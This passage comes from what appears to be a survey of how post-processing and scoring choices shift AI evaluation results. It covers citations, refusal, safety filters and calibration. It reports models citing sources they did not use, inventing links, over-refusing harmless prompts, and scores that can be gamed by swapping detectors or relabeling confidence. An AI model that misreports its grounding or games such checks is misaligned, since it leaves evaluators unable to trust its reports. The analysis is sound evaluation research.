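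The rates depend on how far the replacement is from the original. Qwen2.5 7B kept the original year in 4.6% of cases when the new one was 2 to 5 years off, and in 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may process a passage but answer from its training data because the date is implausible, which is different from ignoring the passage. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave both the passage's number and the one from its training data, with a note that the source looked wrong. These answers count as following the passage.

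An early version of the experiment edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether entailment models could identify which answers came from memory, and none did better than chance. The researchers attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That can't explain the result here, because the edit had removed the original number from every passage, so an accurate entailment model should have rejected these citations. On Qwen2.5 7B, citations for answers from memory had a higher average entailment score (0.33) than citations for answers from the passages (0.21), even though nearly all of the latter pointed to a passage containing the right number. The experiment mainly shows that these entailment models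 are poor at detecting a changed number.

Their broader conclusion still holds for unedited passages, and no experiment is needed to show it. If the model has memorized the figure 1,250 and the passage also gives 1,250, the passage supports the answer whether or not the model used it. Even a perfectly accurate check of support therefore can't show whether the model used the passage.

A better signal is how much the model's confidence in the number changes when the passages are removed. But this signal requires access to the model's probabilities, and at best 45% of the answers it flagged came from memory. It also measures what the model knows more than what the model used to answer. Qwen2.5 7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, but in 191 of them it followed the edited passages.

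### Citations that lead to a summary

Traceability becomes a problem when another program rewrites the sources before the model reads them. Mody studied programs that compress retrieved passages to save computation, and scored each system's citations in two ways. *Emitted* precision checks a citation against the compressed text that the model saw. *Grounded* precision checks it against sentences in the original passages. These are the results on 944 ASQA questions, when each program had to reduce the text to a quarter of its length or less:

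| What the model reads | Emitted precision | Grounded precision |
|---|---|---|
| Full passages | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Sentences copied from the passages | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Summaries written by RECOMP | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Passages with words deleted by LLMLingua-2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The summarizer RECOMP has easily the highest emitted precision of the options, but its grounded precision is far lower than when the model is given the full passages. Its summaries were about 8% as long as the originals, and an answer that repeats a short summary will usually agree with it. In one example, the model wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary that gave the same number. The citation received full credit, although the summary had no link to any source.

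Mody uses the term *attribution laundering* for treating agreement with text that a compressor wrote as evidence of support from the original sources. The copied sentences don't have this problem because each keeps a label identifying its source.

RECOMP's summaries have no such labels, so Mody had to recover the sources. For each piece of summary text, a program found the 10 most similar source sentences by word overlap. An entailment model then kept any sentence that supported the whole piece on its own. If none did, a citation to that piece scored zero. Only about 41% of the pieces had a recovered source, so many citations scored zero without any check of the statement against a source.

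The same entailment model recovered the sources and scored the citations, which creates the circularity discussed earlier, and no human labels were available to calibrate it. Two results suggest that RECOMP's grounded precision of 0.12 is too low. LLMLingua-2 only deletes words, so most of what remains should have a basis in the passages, yet its grounded precision is even lower. RECOMP's figures also look inconsistent. If 41% of the cited pieces have a supporting source and 86% of the citations agree with their piece, both must be true for at least 27% of citations. In those cases the source supports the summary and the summary supports the statement, so grounded precision should be at least 0.27. This assumes that the model cites pieces with and without a recovered source equally often, but the gap is large enough to suggest errors by the entailment model.

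Mody rescored the saved answers to 100 of the questions with TRUE, the classifier used in ALCE. Emitted precision was 0.78 and grounded precision was 0.13, or 0.14 when TRUE also recovered the sources. The large gap therefore doesn't depend on one entailment model. But TRUE searched the same 10 candidates and also required a single sentence to support the whole piece, so it could repeat many of the same misses. People could settle the question by reading a sample of the summaries alongside the five original passages.

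### One rule in the scoring code

The scoring error that Mody found, described earlier, shows how much one line of code can change a precision score. Correcting it lowered precision for the full passages by about 0.05 on ASQA. On QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, precision fell from 0.4992 to 0.4826.

Mody applied the old and new rules to the same set of entailment scores, so the rule alone accounts for the difference. The rule change affected 98 of the 944 ASQA questions and lowered their precision by an average of about 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. The overall drop of 0.05 is larger than the 0.02 difference between full passages and copied sentences in the table above. Two research groups using different rules could easily have reached opposite conclusions about whether full passages or copied sentences work better.

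### Notes passed between agents

Compression also happens inside research assistants that divide the work among several agents. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems. In one of them, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited internal notes by their ID numbers. Readers can't open those notes, even if they support the text.

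In another system, Nvidia's AI-Q, one agent extracts snippets from single web pages and another combines findings into notes. An automatic check found mistakes in 3.8% of the sampled snippets and 70.8% of the sampled sentences in the notes. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the agent writing the final report the snippets instead of the notes, citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 and precision from 87.6 to 94.1, while the reports' quality score hardly changed.

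This fix is promising, but the 5-point gain in recall is uncertain because each recall figure has a standard error of about 4 points. The fix also has the final agent read different material and write a new report, so it is not a patch. A patch applied to a finished report could replace a note's number with the web address of its source, but only if the system had recorded which pages each note came from.

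### What a back-filled citation can show

Wallat and colleagues describe citations added after writing as "unfaithful to the model by design." That is clearly right when the model answered without seeing any documents, since the cited document can't have affected the answer. It is less clear when the model had read the passages, because their definition of a faithful citation doesn't specify when the citation must be chosen. If the model took the bridge's length from passage 2 and a patch later added a citation to passage 2, that citation meets all three conditions.

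But the patch would have attached passage 2 even if the model had recalled the length from memory, so the citation is not evidence of how the model produced the answer. Similarly, if a patch raises citation recall by 20 points but leaves the text byte-identical, the model's grounding has not improved, because the model relied on its sources to the same extent in both conditions.

Citations that the model writes itself are more plausible evidence that it relied on the sources than citations added afterwards, since the same process could produce both the answer and the citation. The planting experiments show that this evidence is weaker than it looks. However a system adds its citations, a developer who claims that it grounds its answers in sources needs to test this by changing the sources.

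The origin of a citation matters much less for checking whether a claim is true. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which compares a statement's content with a source, from *contributive* attribution, which identifies the training data that influenced a model. A corroborative source would serve equally well if a different model had written the same sentence.

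Abbas and colleagues take the stricter view that a passage cannot confirm a claim the model did not draw from it. This seems too strong. An engineering survey is good evidence of a bridge's length whether or not the model read it, and if the survey and the model's memory are independent, their agreement may even add some confidence.

A more serious problem is that a patch can cite the passage that agrees with the model and ignore those that don't. Suppose the model outputs a length of 1,250 meters from memory, and the patch searches five passages. One gives 1,250 and the other four give 1,150, so the patch cites the first. Citation recall and precision are both perfect, and a reader who follows the link sees nothing wrong. The citation would be more useful if the patch also searched for passages that contradict the statement and showed them to the reader, which wouldn't require changing the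 answer.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. ALCE's definition of recall discourages both choices, because each scores zero for that statement, while a citation added afterward to any passage that supports it scores 1.

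## Audits of deployed research assistants

Commercial research assistants, or *deep research agents*, search the web over many steps and write a long report with links to sources. Outsiders can read the reports but not most of the software behind them. Anthropic has published some details of its citation steps, and three research groups have audited the citations that such systems produce.

### A separate agent for citations

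Claude's Research feature adds citations last, according to Anthropic's June 2025 engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the work, sends out subagents to search, and writes the report from their findings. It then passes the report to a citation agent, which decides where the citations go.

*Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的* (ArthurChiao, 2025), a Chinese translation of the post, reproduces the agents' prompts in English. The lead agent's prompt forbids citations and reference lists. The citation agent may add citations only where a source directly supports a claim, and may not change anything else, including spaces. A check then removes the citations from its output and rejects the output if the remaining text differs from the original report.

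This makes the citation agent a patch in the strict sense, with a built-in test for identical text. The test covers only the wording, so whether the sources support the claims depends on how well the agent follows its prompt, where its task is to "enhance user trust by generating correct, appropriate citations." Willison (2025) notes in *Anthropic*, a short commentary on the post, that these are example prompts, so the product may include other checks.

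Anthropic reports that the multi-agent system, with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal research evaluation. It says such systems do better mainly because they process much more text, and it gives no separate figure for the citation step. Citation accuracy was one of five criteria Anthropic's automatic judge used to score research reports, so the citation agent may have contributed to the gain.

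The citation agent can't correct a poor choice of sources. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of the system chose pages optimized for search engines over more authoritative ones, such as academic papers. The company reduced this problem by changing the prompts.

### Citations with guaranteed pointers

Anthropic also offers the Citations API to developers who build their own products on Claude. It works differently from the Research feature. Claude writes citation markers as it answers, and the only post-processing is done by software that converts each marker into a quoted passage and its location.

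Anthropic's *Citations* documentation guarantees "valid pointers to the provided documents." Software extracts each quotation from the document itself, so the model can't invent one. The quotation may still not support the claim, and some claims may have no citation. Anthropic warns developers that a prompt asking for only JSON, a structured data format, may produce few citations or none. Such a formatting instruction can therefore lower a citation score.

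In its announcement of the feature, Anthropic (2025) quotes the head of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, as saying that the company reduced "source hallucinations and formatting issues from 10% to 0%" and got 20% more references per response. The announcement includes no ablation, and the first figure combines two problems. The conversion software would remove many formatting errors whatever the model wrote, so if most of the 10% were malformed references, most of the improvement would come from software. Endex also stopped using elaborate prompts about references, which could have changed the answers themselves. The additional references may be useful, but counting them doesn't show whether they support the claims.

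In its own evaluations, Anthropic found that its citation feature increased "recall accuracy" by "up to 15%" over most developers' own citation systems. The 15% figure is a maximum, so the typical gain may be much smaller.

### Three tests for each citation

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. They ran every model in an agent of their own, so the results describe the models rather than the companies' products, which may have their own citation steps. A program split each report into sentences and matched them to their citations. Each citation then went through three tests:

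- **Link works:** a program can open the page.
- **Relevant content:** a language model judges that the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** a language model judges that the page supports the facts in the claim. If the facts are missing or the judge is uncertain, the citation fails.

These are six of the results. The last column gives the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

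| Model | Link works | Relevant | Facts supported | Cited reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% | 40.0% |

More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. The 11 frontier models all scored above 80% on relevance, but only 39–77% on factual support, with an average of 55%. The links usually led to working pages on the right topic, but those pages often didn't support the claims they were cited for.

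The first two tests, whether the links work and whether the cited pages are on topic, are the easiest to pass with post-processing. A link checker can remove dead links and a keyword search can find a page on the right topic, but neither can make a page support the claim it is cited for.

The exact support figures are less certain than the gap. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. Models often cite this way, but the citation may belong to only some of those sentences. Counting only the last sentence would probably give the same reports higher scores.

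The judge may also have been too strict, like the citation judges that Leung and colleagues tested. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50–100 judgments by hand to calibrate their judge but don't report an error rate. The relevance judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page. If the fact check had the same limit, it would have missed any support later in the page.

Missing reports distort some comparisons. Pixtral Large has a higher support score than GPT-5.4, but it produced a cited report for only a sixth of the questions. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but several of their success rates are mathematically impossible with 130 questions, and all of them are possible with 30. If each model was asked 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

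### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times an agent could use its tools, such as web search, before it finished.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, relevant | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, relevant | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 78.6% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 45.9% | 92.3% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 43.0% | 100.0% | 69.2% |
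| 50 | 96.5% | 38.0% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 99.1% | 35.5% | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 37.2% | 100.0% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 99.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 57.9% |

Factual support fell by 62 points for GPT-5.4, a loss of about four fifths, and by 22 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Relevance and the share of working links stayed above 92% throughout, so an evaluator who tracked only those two measures would have missed the decline.

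Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload: a model with more sources finds suitable pages but confuses the facts in them. This is plausible, but the agents also wrote a new report at each limit. Agents that searched more may have made more specific claims, which are harder to support. They may also have written longer passages between citations, in which case the program would have assigned more sentences to each citation. The percentages for Claude are consistent with samples of fewer than 50 citations at each limit, so differences of a few points between neighboring rows mean little.

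### Invented links

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited pages exist. They tried every link in saved reports from two deep research agents and eight models with web search, all made by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called a dead link *stale* if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed. Dead links with no archived copy were probably invented.

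Depending on the system, 5–18% of links failed and 3–13% were probably invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest share of probably invented links, at 13.3%, and also cited the most links, at 113 per question.

The two agents' pooled invention rate was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the search models. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight search models, so the pooled rate reflects Google's agent more than research agents in general.

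The archive is incomplete, so some links that look invented may lead to real pages that it never saved. Four of OpenAI's search models gave about 110 dead links in total, none of which had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues conclude that the models made up all of these links. But a search tool may have added a tracking code to real addresses, and the archive might have no record of the altered versions.

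### Repair with a link checker

Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models urlhealth, an 83-line link checker that tries a link and searches the archive if the page is missing. The models answered 435 expert-written questions and could check and correct their links over several rounds.

| Model | Failed links, before | Failed links, after | Reduction | Unclassified links, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
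| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 26-fold | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 79-fold | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 6.4-fold | 20.2% |

The models made the corrections themselves, so this is not a pure fixed-text patch. A model could replace a link, drop it or rewrite the claim, so the final answers may differ from the originals in more than their links. The result also depended on the model's ability. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the checker but kept proposing flagged links for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links still failed.

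Rao and colleagues did not measure whether the cited pages supported the claims after the repair. A model could therefore have replaced a dead link with a working link to a page that doesn't support the claim, and this would still count as a success.

The final failure rates are probably too low, because the checker could not classify 10–20% of links, in part because many websites block automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclassified links from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. If the same share of unclassified links was dead after the repair, the actual failure rates were roughly 1.5–3%, which is still a large improvement. The detailed results for GPT-5.1 list 0.6% of links as stale and 1.8% as probably invented, a total of 2.4%, but they may include links that the model proposed and later dropped.

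The starting rates are uncertain too. In the main study, Rao and colleagues took these models' links from records of their web searches, which can include pages that an answer never cites. Those records contained 46 links per question for GPT-5.1, compared with 11 in the repair experiment. If the starting rates come from the same records, part of the improvement comes from counting a different set of links.

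A program that patched dead links after the model finished would be simple to build. It could delete every dead link, which would reduce the failure rate to zero but leave some claims without a source. It could instead replace a stale link with the archived copy, which would restore the evidence without changing the sentence.

### Unsupported statements in live products

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) audited ChatGPT, Perplexity, You.com, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini as the public uses them. They collected answers by running scripts in a web browser, because the developer versions didn't provide everything they needed. They then used GPT-5 to judge whether each listed source supported each statement, including sources that the statement didn't cite.

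This design separates two problems that a citation score usually combines. In an example from the study, an answer has six relevant statements, five sources and seven citations:

- **Citation accuracy** is 4/7, because four of the seven citations lead to a source that supports the statement.
- **Citation thoroughness** is 4/10, because there are ten pairs of a statement and a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them.
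- **Unsupported statements** are 1/6, because one statement has no support in any listed source.

A perfect patch could remove the three wrong citations and add the six missing ones, raising accuracy and thoroughness to 100%. One statement in six would still be unsupported because none of the listed sources supports it.

Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the products. In deep research mode, 74.6% of You.com's statements and 97.5% of Perplexity's had no support in any listed source. If these figures are right, even a perfect patch that used only the listed sources could support at most about 25% of You.com's statements and 2.5% of Perplexity's.

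The 97.5% figure for Perplexity is hard to believe. An accurate citation requires a supported statement, so Perplexity could reach even 40% citation accuracy only by placing almost all its citations on the few supported statements. It seems more likely that a failure to collect or read Perplexity's sources explains at least part of the figure. The audit excluded about 15% of all linked pages because it could not read them, so a statement supported only by one of those pages would probably count as unsupported.

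The judge is another source of error. In a sample of 100 cases, its decisions correlated at 0.62 with human labels, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. They ran about 80,000 checks and advise readers to treat the results as descriptive. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that unsupported statements are common than of any product's exact rate or rank.

Some products also listed many sources that their answers never cited, which can make an answer look better supported than it is. On debate questions, 54.7% of GPT-5's deep research answers and 94.8% of Copilot's gave only one side. Adding citations to a finished answer can't make it balanced, and an answer can be one-sided even if every citation is accurate.

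### Scores without a visible cause

In all the audits, working links and relevant pages are much more common than factual support. The audits can't show how much of any score comes from the model rather than other software. Suppose 99% of links work in two products. In one, the model copies addresses correctly from its search results, while in the other, the model invents one address in ten and a program removes most of the bad ones. The two products' reports could look the same to an auditor.

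Rao and colleagues tried to explain why OpenAI's agent invented fewer links than Google's. They suggest that OpenAI might allow links only to pages the agent has visited, but say they can't verify this without access to the system. A better model or a link checker could also explain the difference.

Part of an audit is easier when the developer has disclosed how the product processes its reports. If Anthropic's Research feature still works as its published prompts describe, an auditor can remove the citations from a report and recover exactly what the lead agent wrote. The auditor could then add citations to that text by keyword matching and compare them with the citation agent's, at least for the sources that the report lists. If a product's pipeline is undisclosed, removing the links leaves text that other software may already have changed.

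## Refusal, safety and calibration scores

Some benchmarks score whether a system declines questions it shouldn't answer, avoids harmful output, or states a confidence that matches its accuracy. Post-processing can change these scores too.

### A 65-point gain in refusal correctness

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on questions about research papers. Some questions are adversarial, meaning they contain a false premise or ask about something the paper doesn't cover. For example, one might ask how the placebo group fared in a study that had no placebo group. The right response is to point out the mistake.

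Under the first scoring criterion, a response could cite only passages from a list prepared in advance. These lists often contained only one passage, and some were empty. A model could therefore reject the false premise, quote a relevant sentence that wasn't on the list, and still score zero. Imran and Solanky replaced this criterion with a looser one, under which a response passes if the model refuses entirely or if every passage it quotes appears in the paper. They report that the change raised "refusal correctness" by roughly 65 points across providers, and attribute the whole rise to the metric.

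The final scores range from 47.8% for gpt-oss-120b to 87.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1. Since gpt-oss-120b can't have gained 65 points, that figure must be an average or come from earlier runs. If it is the average for these eight models, their mean score rose from about 9% to 74%.

The old scores were almost certainly too low. A Gemini model also compared each answer with an expected answer that rejects the premise. The models averaged between 4.5 and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy on the adversarial questions, where an answer that accepted the premise should have scored 1. Most of the 65 points therefore probably restored credit the models had earned, although another Gemini model wrote the questions and no one has systematically checked them by hand.

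But the new criterion doesn't check whether the response rejected the premise. Suppose a study had no placebo group, but a model answers that the placebo group improved by 12% and quotes a real sentence from the paper about a 12% improvement among treated patients. That answer passes because the quotation is genuine. A response that correctly says there was no placebo group fails if it slightly misquotes the paper.

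The new score is a stricter version of the benchmark's citation accuracy, which is the share of quotations that appear in the paper. One bad quotation fails the whole answer, so models that quote more have more chances to fail. If each quotation has an 80% chance of matching the paper, about the average for these models, an answer with one quotation passes 80% of the time and an answer with three passes 51% of the time. The low score for gpt-oss-120b may therefore reflect its quotations more than its response to false premises.

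The sample was also small. All the scores are multiples of 1/23, so each model probably answered 23 adversarial questions, and the 13-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 amounts to three answers.

The new score is useful for checking whether the quotations are real, but it misleads anyone who takes "refusal correctness" to mean that the model notices false premises. For each adversarial question, the dataset already includes a sentence stating what is wrong with the question, so a second check could compare the response with that sentence.

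### Deciding whether a response is a refusal

Many benchmarks measure only whether the model declined to answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to detect a refusal: search the response for phrases such as "I can't help", run a classifier trained to recognize refusals, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge. Switching between them can change a model's refusal rate even when its responses stay the same.

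*Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) compared a rule-based method with a trained classifier on the same set of responses from a Qwen model. The rules flagged 24.5% of the responses as refusals, and the classifier flagged 29.5%. Human reviewers checked 100 responses that only the classifier had flagged and found that 98 were refusals, so nearly all of the extra 5 points seem to be real. But the classifier was trained on Qwen's responses and, according to the paper, may be less sensitive to the way other models phrase refusals. Switching from the rules to this classifier could therefore raise Qwen's measured refusal rate more than a competitor's.

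Keyword lists can also flag responses that aren't refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) checked 67 flagged responses by hand and found that 63 were refusals. The other four were long, substantive answers with a refusal phrase in the middle. All 54 responses that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals. Because the check covered only flagged responses, it doesn't show how many refusals the list missed.

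A trained classifier isn't always better than phrase matching at detecting refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching for XSTest, a benchmark containing harmless questions that sound dangerous, along with unsafe counterparts, and cites an earlier study in which phrase matching came close to three human annotators' judgments. In its own comparison on fine-tuned Gemma models, the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3 usually found fewer refusals of harmless questions than phrase matching did. For the base model, which had no instruction training and no standard way of refusing, phrase matching found fewer (0.4% against 3.2%). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) favors a different classifier, WildGuard, which agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of XSTest responses, against 90.0% for phrase matching.

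Some of the remaining disagreement is over responses that have no correct label. WildGuard's agreement with people fell to 89.5% when the comparison used a majority label for every response, and many of the disputed responses asked for clarification or offered partial help. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. A model that often gives partial help could therefore gain or lose many points depending on how the benchmark counts such responses.

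A better refusal detector usually brings the score closer to what the model did, so in this case the patched score is better both for judging the model and for choosing a product. However, detecting more refusals makes a model look safer on harmful requests and more overcautious on harmless ones, so a developer could misleadingly improve both scores by using a sensitive detector on harmful requests and a crude one on harmless requests.

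### Filters that block harmful output

An output filter is a program, often another language model, that reads each finished response and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, 100 of them harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of the harmful ones. Ten harmful responses reach users, so the system's harmful-output rate is 1%, although the model's rate is still 10%.

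The filter will also block some harmless responses. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, it blocks 18 of them. A filter that blocked everything would have a harmful-output rate of zero, so this rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives unusually clear figures for a system with and without its filters. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce images that break its rules, generated the images, and used an automatic grader to identify those that broke the rules. It then worked out which of the rule-breaking images its filters would have caught. One filter checks prompts and another checks images.

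| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of those caught by either filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Rule-breaking images missed by both filters | 27 (0.9%) | 58 (0.8%) |

The two modes look equally safe in the last row, but the standard mode produced more than three times as many rule-breaking images per attempt. OpenAI attributes this to training the thinking mode to turn a bad request into a safe image. The last row is the relevant one for ChatGPT users, but the second is needed to judge whether the training worked or what would happen if the filters failed.

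Only the image filter is post-processing, since the prompt filter acts before the model generates an image. With the image filter alone, 2.8% of images in standard mode and 1.5% in thinking mode would have broken the rules and reached the user.

The filters also caught a smaller share of the thinking mode's bad images, perhaps because the ones that remained were less obvious. If they had caught 96.1% of these too, the thinking mode's final rate would have been about 0.3% rather than 0.8%. A filter that works well on one model therefore may not work equally well on another.

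OpenAI also reports a "safe output" score of about 99% for each mode. An image counts as safe if it follows the rules or if the filters catch it, so blocking harmless images would not lower this score. The table does not include a false-alarm rate.

OpenAI's later *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* sorts results into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images shown. For sexual content, the main model produced a safe image for 10.4% of prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to an unsafe image being shown. Blocking provided most of the measured protection in this category. But the blocked group may include requests that a filter stopped before the model drew anything, so these figures don't show how often the model itself produces unsafe images.

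### The cost in harmless answers

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, measured how a filter affects responses to both harmful and harmless prompts. They had a small Qwen model respond once to each of 970 prompts, 720 labeled harmful and 250 harmless, and saved the responses. They then calculated what users would have received with several arrangements of the filter, Jev, a model that outputs a probability for a yes-or-no judgment. Because the Qwen responses are the same in every row of the table, all the differences between rows come from the filter.

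| Arrangement | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts not answered |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 (73.2%) | 3 (1.2%) |
| Strict prompt filter | 17 (2.4%) | 27 (10.8%) |
| Lenient prompt filter | 47 (6.5%) | 4 (1.6%) |
| Lenient prompt filter and output filter | 40 (5.6%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The strict filter blocked nearly all the harmful prompts, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones ninefold. Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals and found that the filter had blocked 24 of the 27 unanswered harmless prompts. A reader who saw only the total might have concluded that the Qwen model itself refused too many harmless prompts.

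The output filter, the only post-processing in the table, had a much smaller effect. It checked the 79 responses to prompts with intermediate scores and blocked 13 of them, seven to harmful prompts and six to harmless ones. One of the six was about how to choke an opponent in judo. Seven of the 13 blocked responses contained harmful content, according to a manual check.

The 73.2% figure counts all answers to harmful prompts, including safe ones. In a random sample of 40 of these answers, a person judged six to be safe. If that share holds for the rest, about 62% of the harmful prompts led to harmful text without a filter.

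Results also look somewhat better on the prompts used for tuning than on new ones. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used 60% of the prompts to choose a threshold that kept refusals of harmless prompts at or below 10%, but the rate on the remaining prompts was 14.0%. The held-out set had only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance could explain much of the difference. Still, a developer who reported only the tuning result would understate how often the model refuses harmless prompts.

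The circularity described earlier can affect filters too. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this problem in its own design, which uses one classifier both to block responses and to measure how many harmful ones remain. In the 1,000-response example, a filter that also did the scoring at the same threshold would miss the same 10 harmful responses, so the system's harmful-response rate would appear to be 0% instead of 1%.

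### Safety scores without the filter

OpenAI takes the opposite approach in its reports on text models. Its main tests of disallowed content leave out system-level safeguards to check that "the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar," according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But OpenAI ran that card's tests of standards for users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place.

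Testing without filters can reveal a decline that users might never notice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that on difficult prompts about sexual content, the share of acceptable responses fell from 85.7% for the previous model to 80.6%. On prompts about gore, it fell from 86.7% to 70.3%. Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI says the product has a further safeguard against graphic erotic content, but the scores don't show how much of the decline it offsets. If a filter caught 90% of the unacceptable sexual content from both models, the share of responses that reached users with such content would be 1.4% for the previous model and 1.9% for the new one, a difference of half a point instead of 5 points.

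Safeguards can also lower a capability score. Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while in Claude Mythos 5 those safeguards are lifted for a small group of partners. When Fable 5 refuses a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

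The first set is closer to what a customer gets, but it counts another model's answers as Fable 5's. The second set contains only Fable 5's own answers, but a zero on a blocked biology question doesn't show whether the underlying model could have answered it. Measuring that would require the version without the safeguards.

### Relabeling confidence

In a well-calibrated system, answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. The evaluator sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight. With $N$ answers in total and $n_b$ of them in bin $b$,

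$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

*SupportCal* (2026), a recent study of calibration methods, uses ten bins of equal width.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence, and 75 are right. All 100 fall in one bin, so the calibration error is 20 percentage points. A patch that relabels every answer as 75% confident reduces the error to zero. The answers don't change, and a user still can't tell the 75 right ones from the 25 wrong ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) states more generally that always predicting the overall rate of correct answers gives perfect calibration.

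*Temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues popularized in 2017, is a more refined patch. A model gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the logits $z$ by one number $\tau$ first:

$$q = \text{softmax}(z/\tau).$$

A $\tau$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal and so lowers the model's confidence. With two possible answers, 95% confidence corresponds to a difference of 2.94 between the logits. Dividing by a $\tau$ of 2.68 reduces the difference to 1.10, which corresponds to 75%. The developer chooses $\tau$ on a separate set of questions with known answers. The temperature that controls randomness in a model's writing uses the same arithmetic, but here a program applies it to saved logits. The answer with the highest logit still has the highest probability.

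The correction can be large for language models. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that the best temperature for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3 on a set of two-choice geography questions. That temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to about 71%.

*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled the saved logits from models' yes-or-no judgments of whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures reduced the calibration error of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and had less effect on Qwen2.5-72B, which was already better calibrated. The rescaling changed none of the yes-or-no answers and hardly changed AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one.

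Many commercial models don't expose their logits, so evaluators ask the model to write its confidence as a number. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that models tend to use only two or three values, which leaves most bins nearly empty and makes the calibration error unreliable. The error is also easy to patch, since changing those two or three values can remove most of it.

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) made the most extreme correction, applying temperature scaling to written confidence on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which narrowed the range of confidences from 50–100% to about 50–62%. The ranking of answers by confidence stayed the same, so a hospital that used only the most confident half of the answers would get the same answers, with the same mistakes, before and after scaling.

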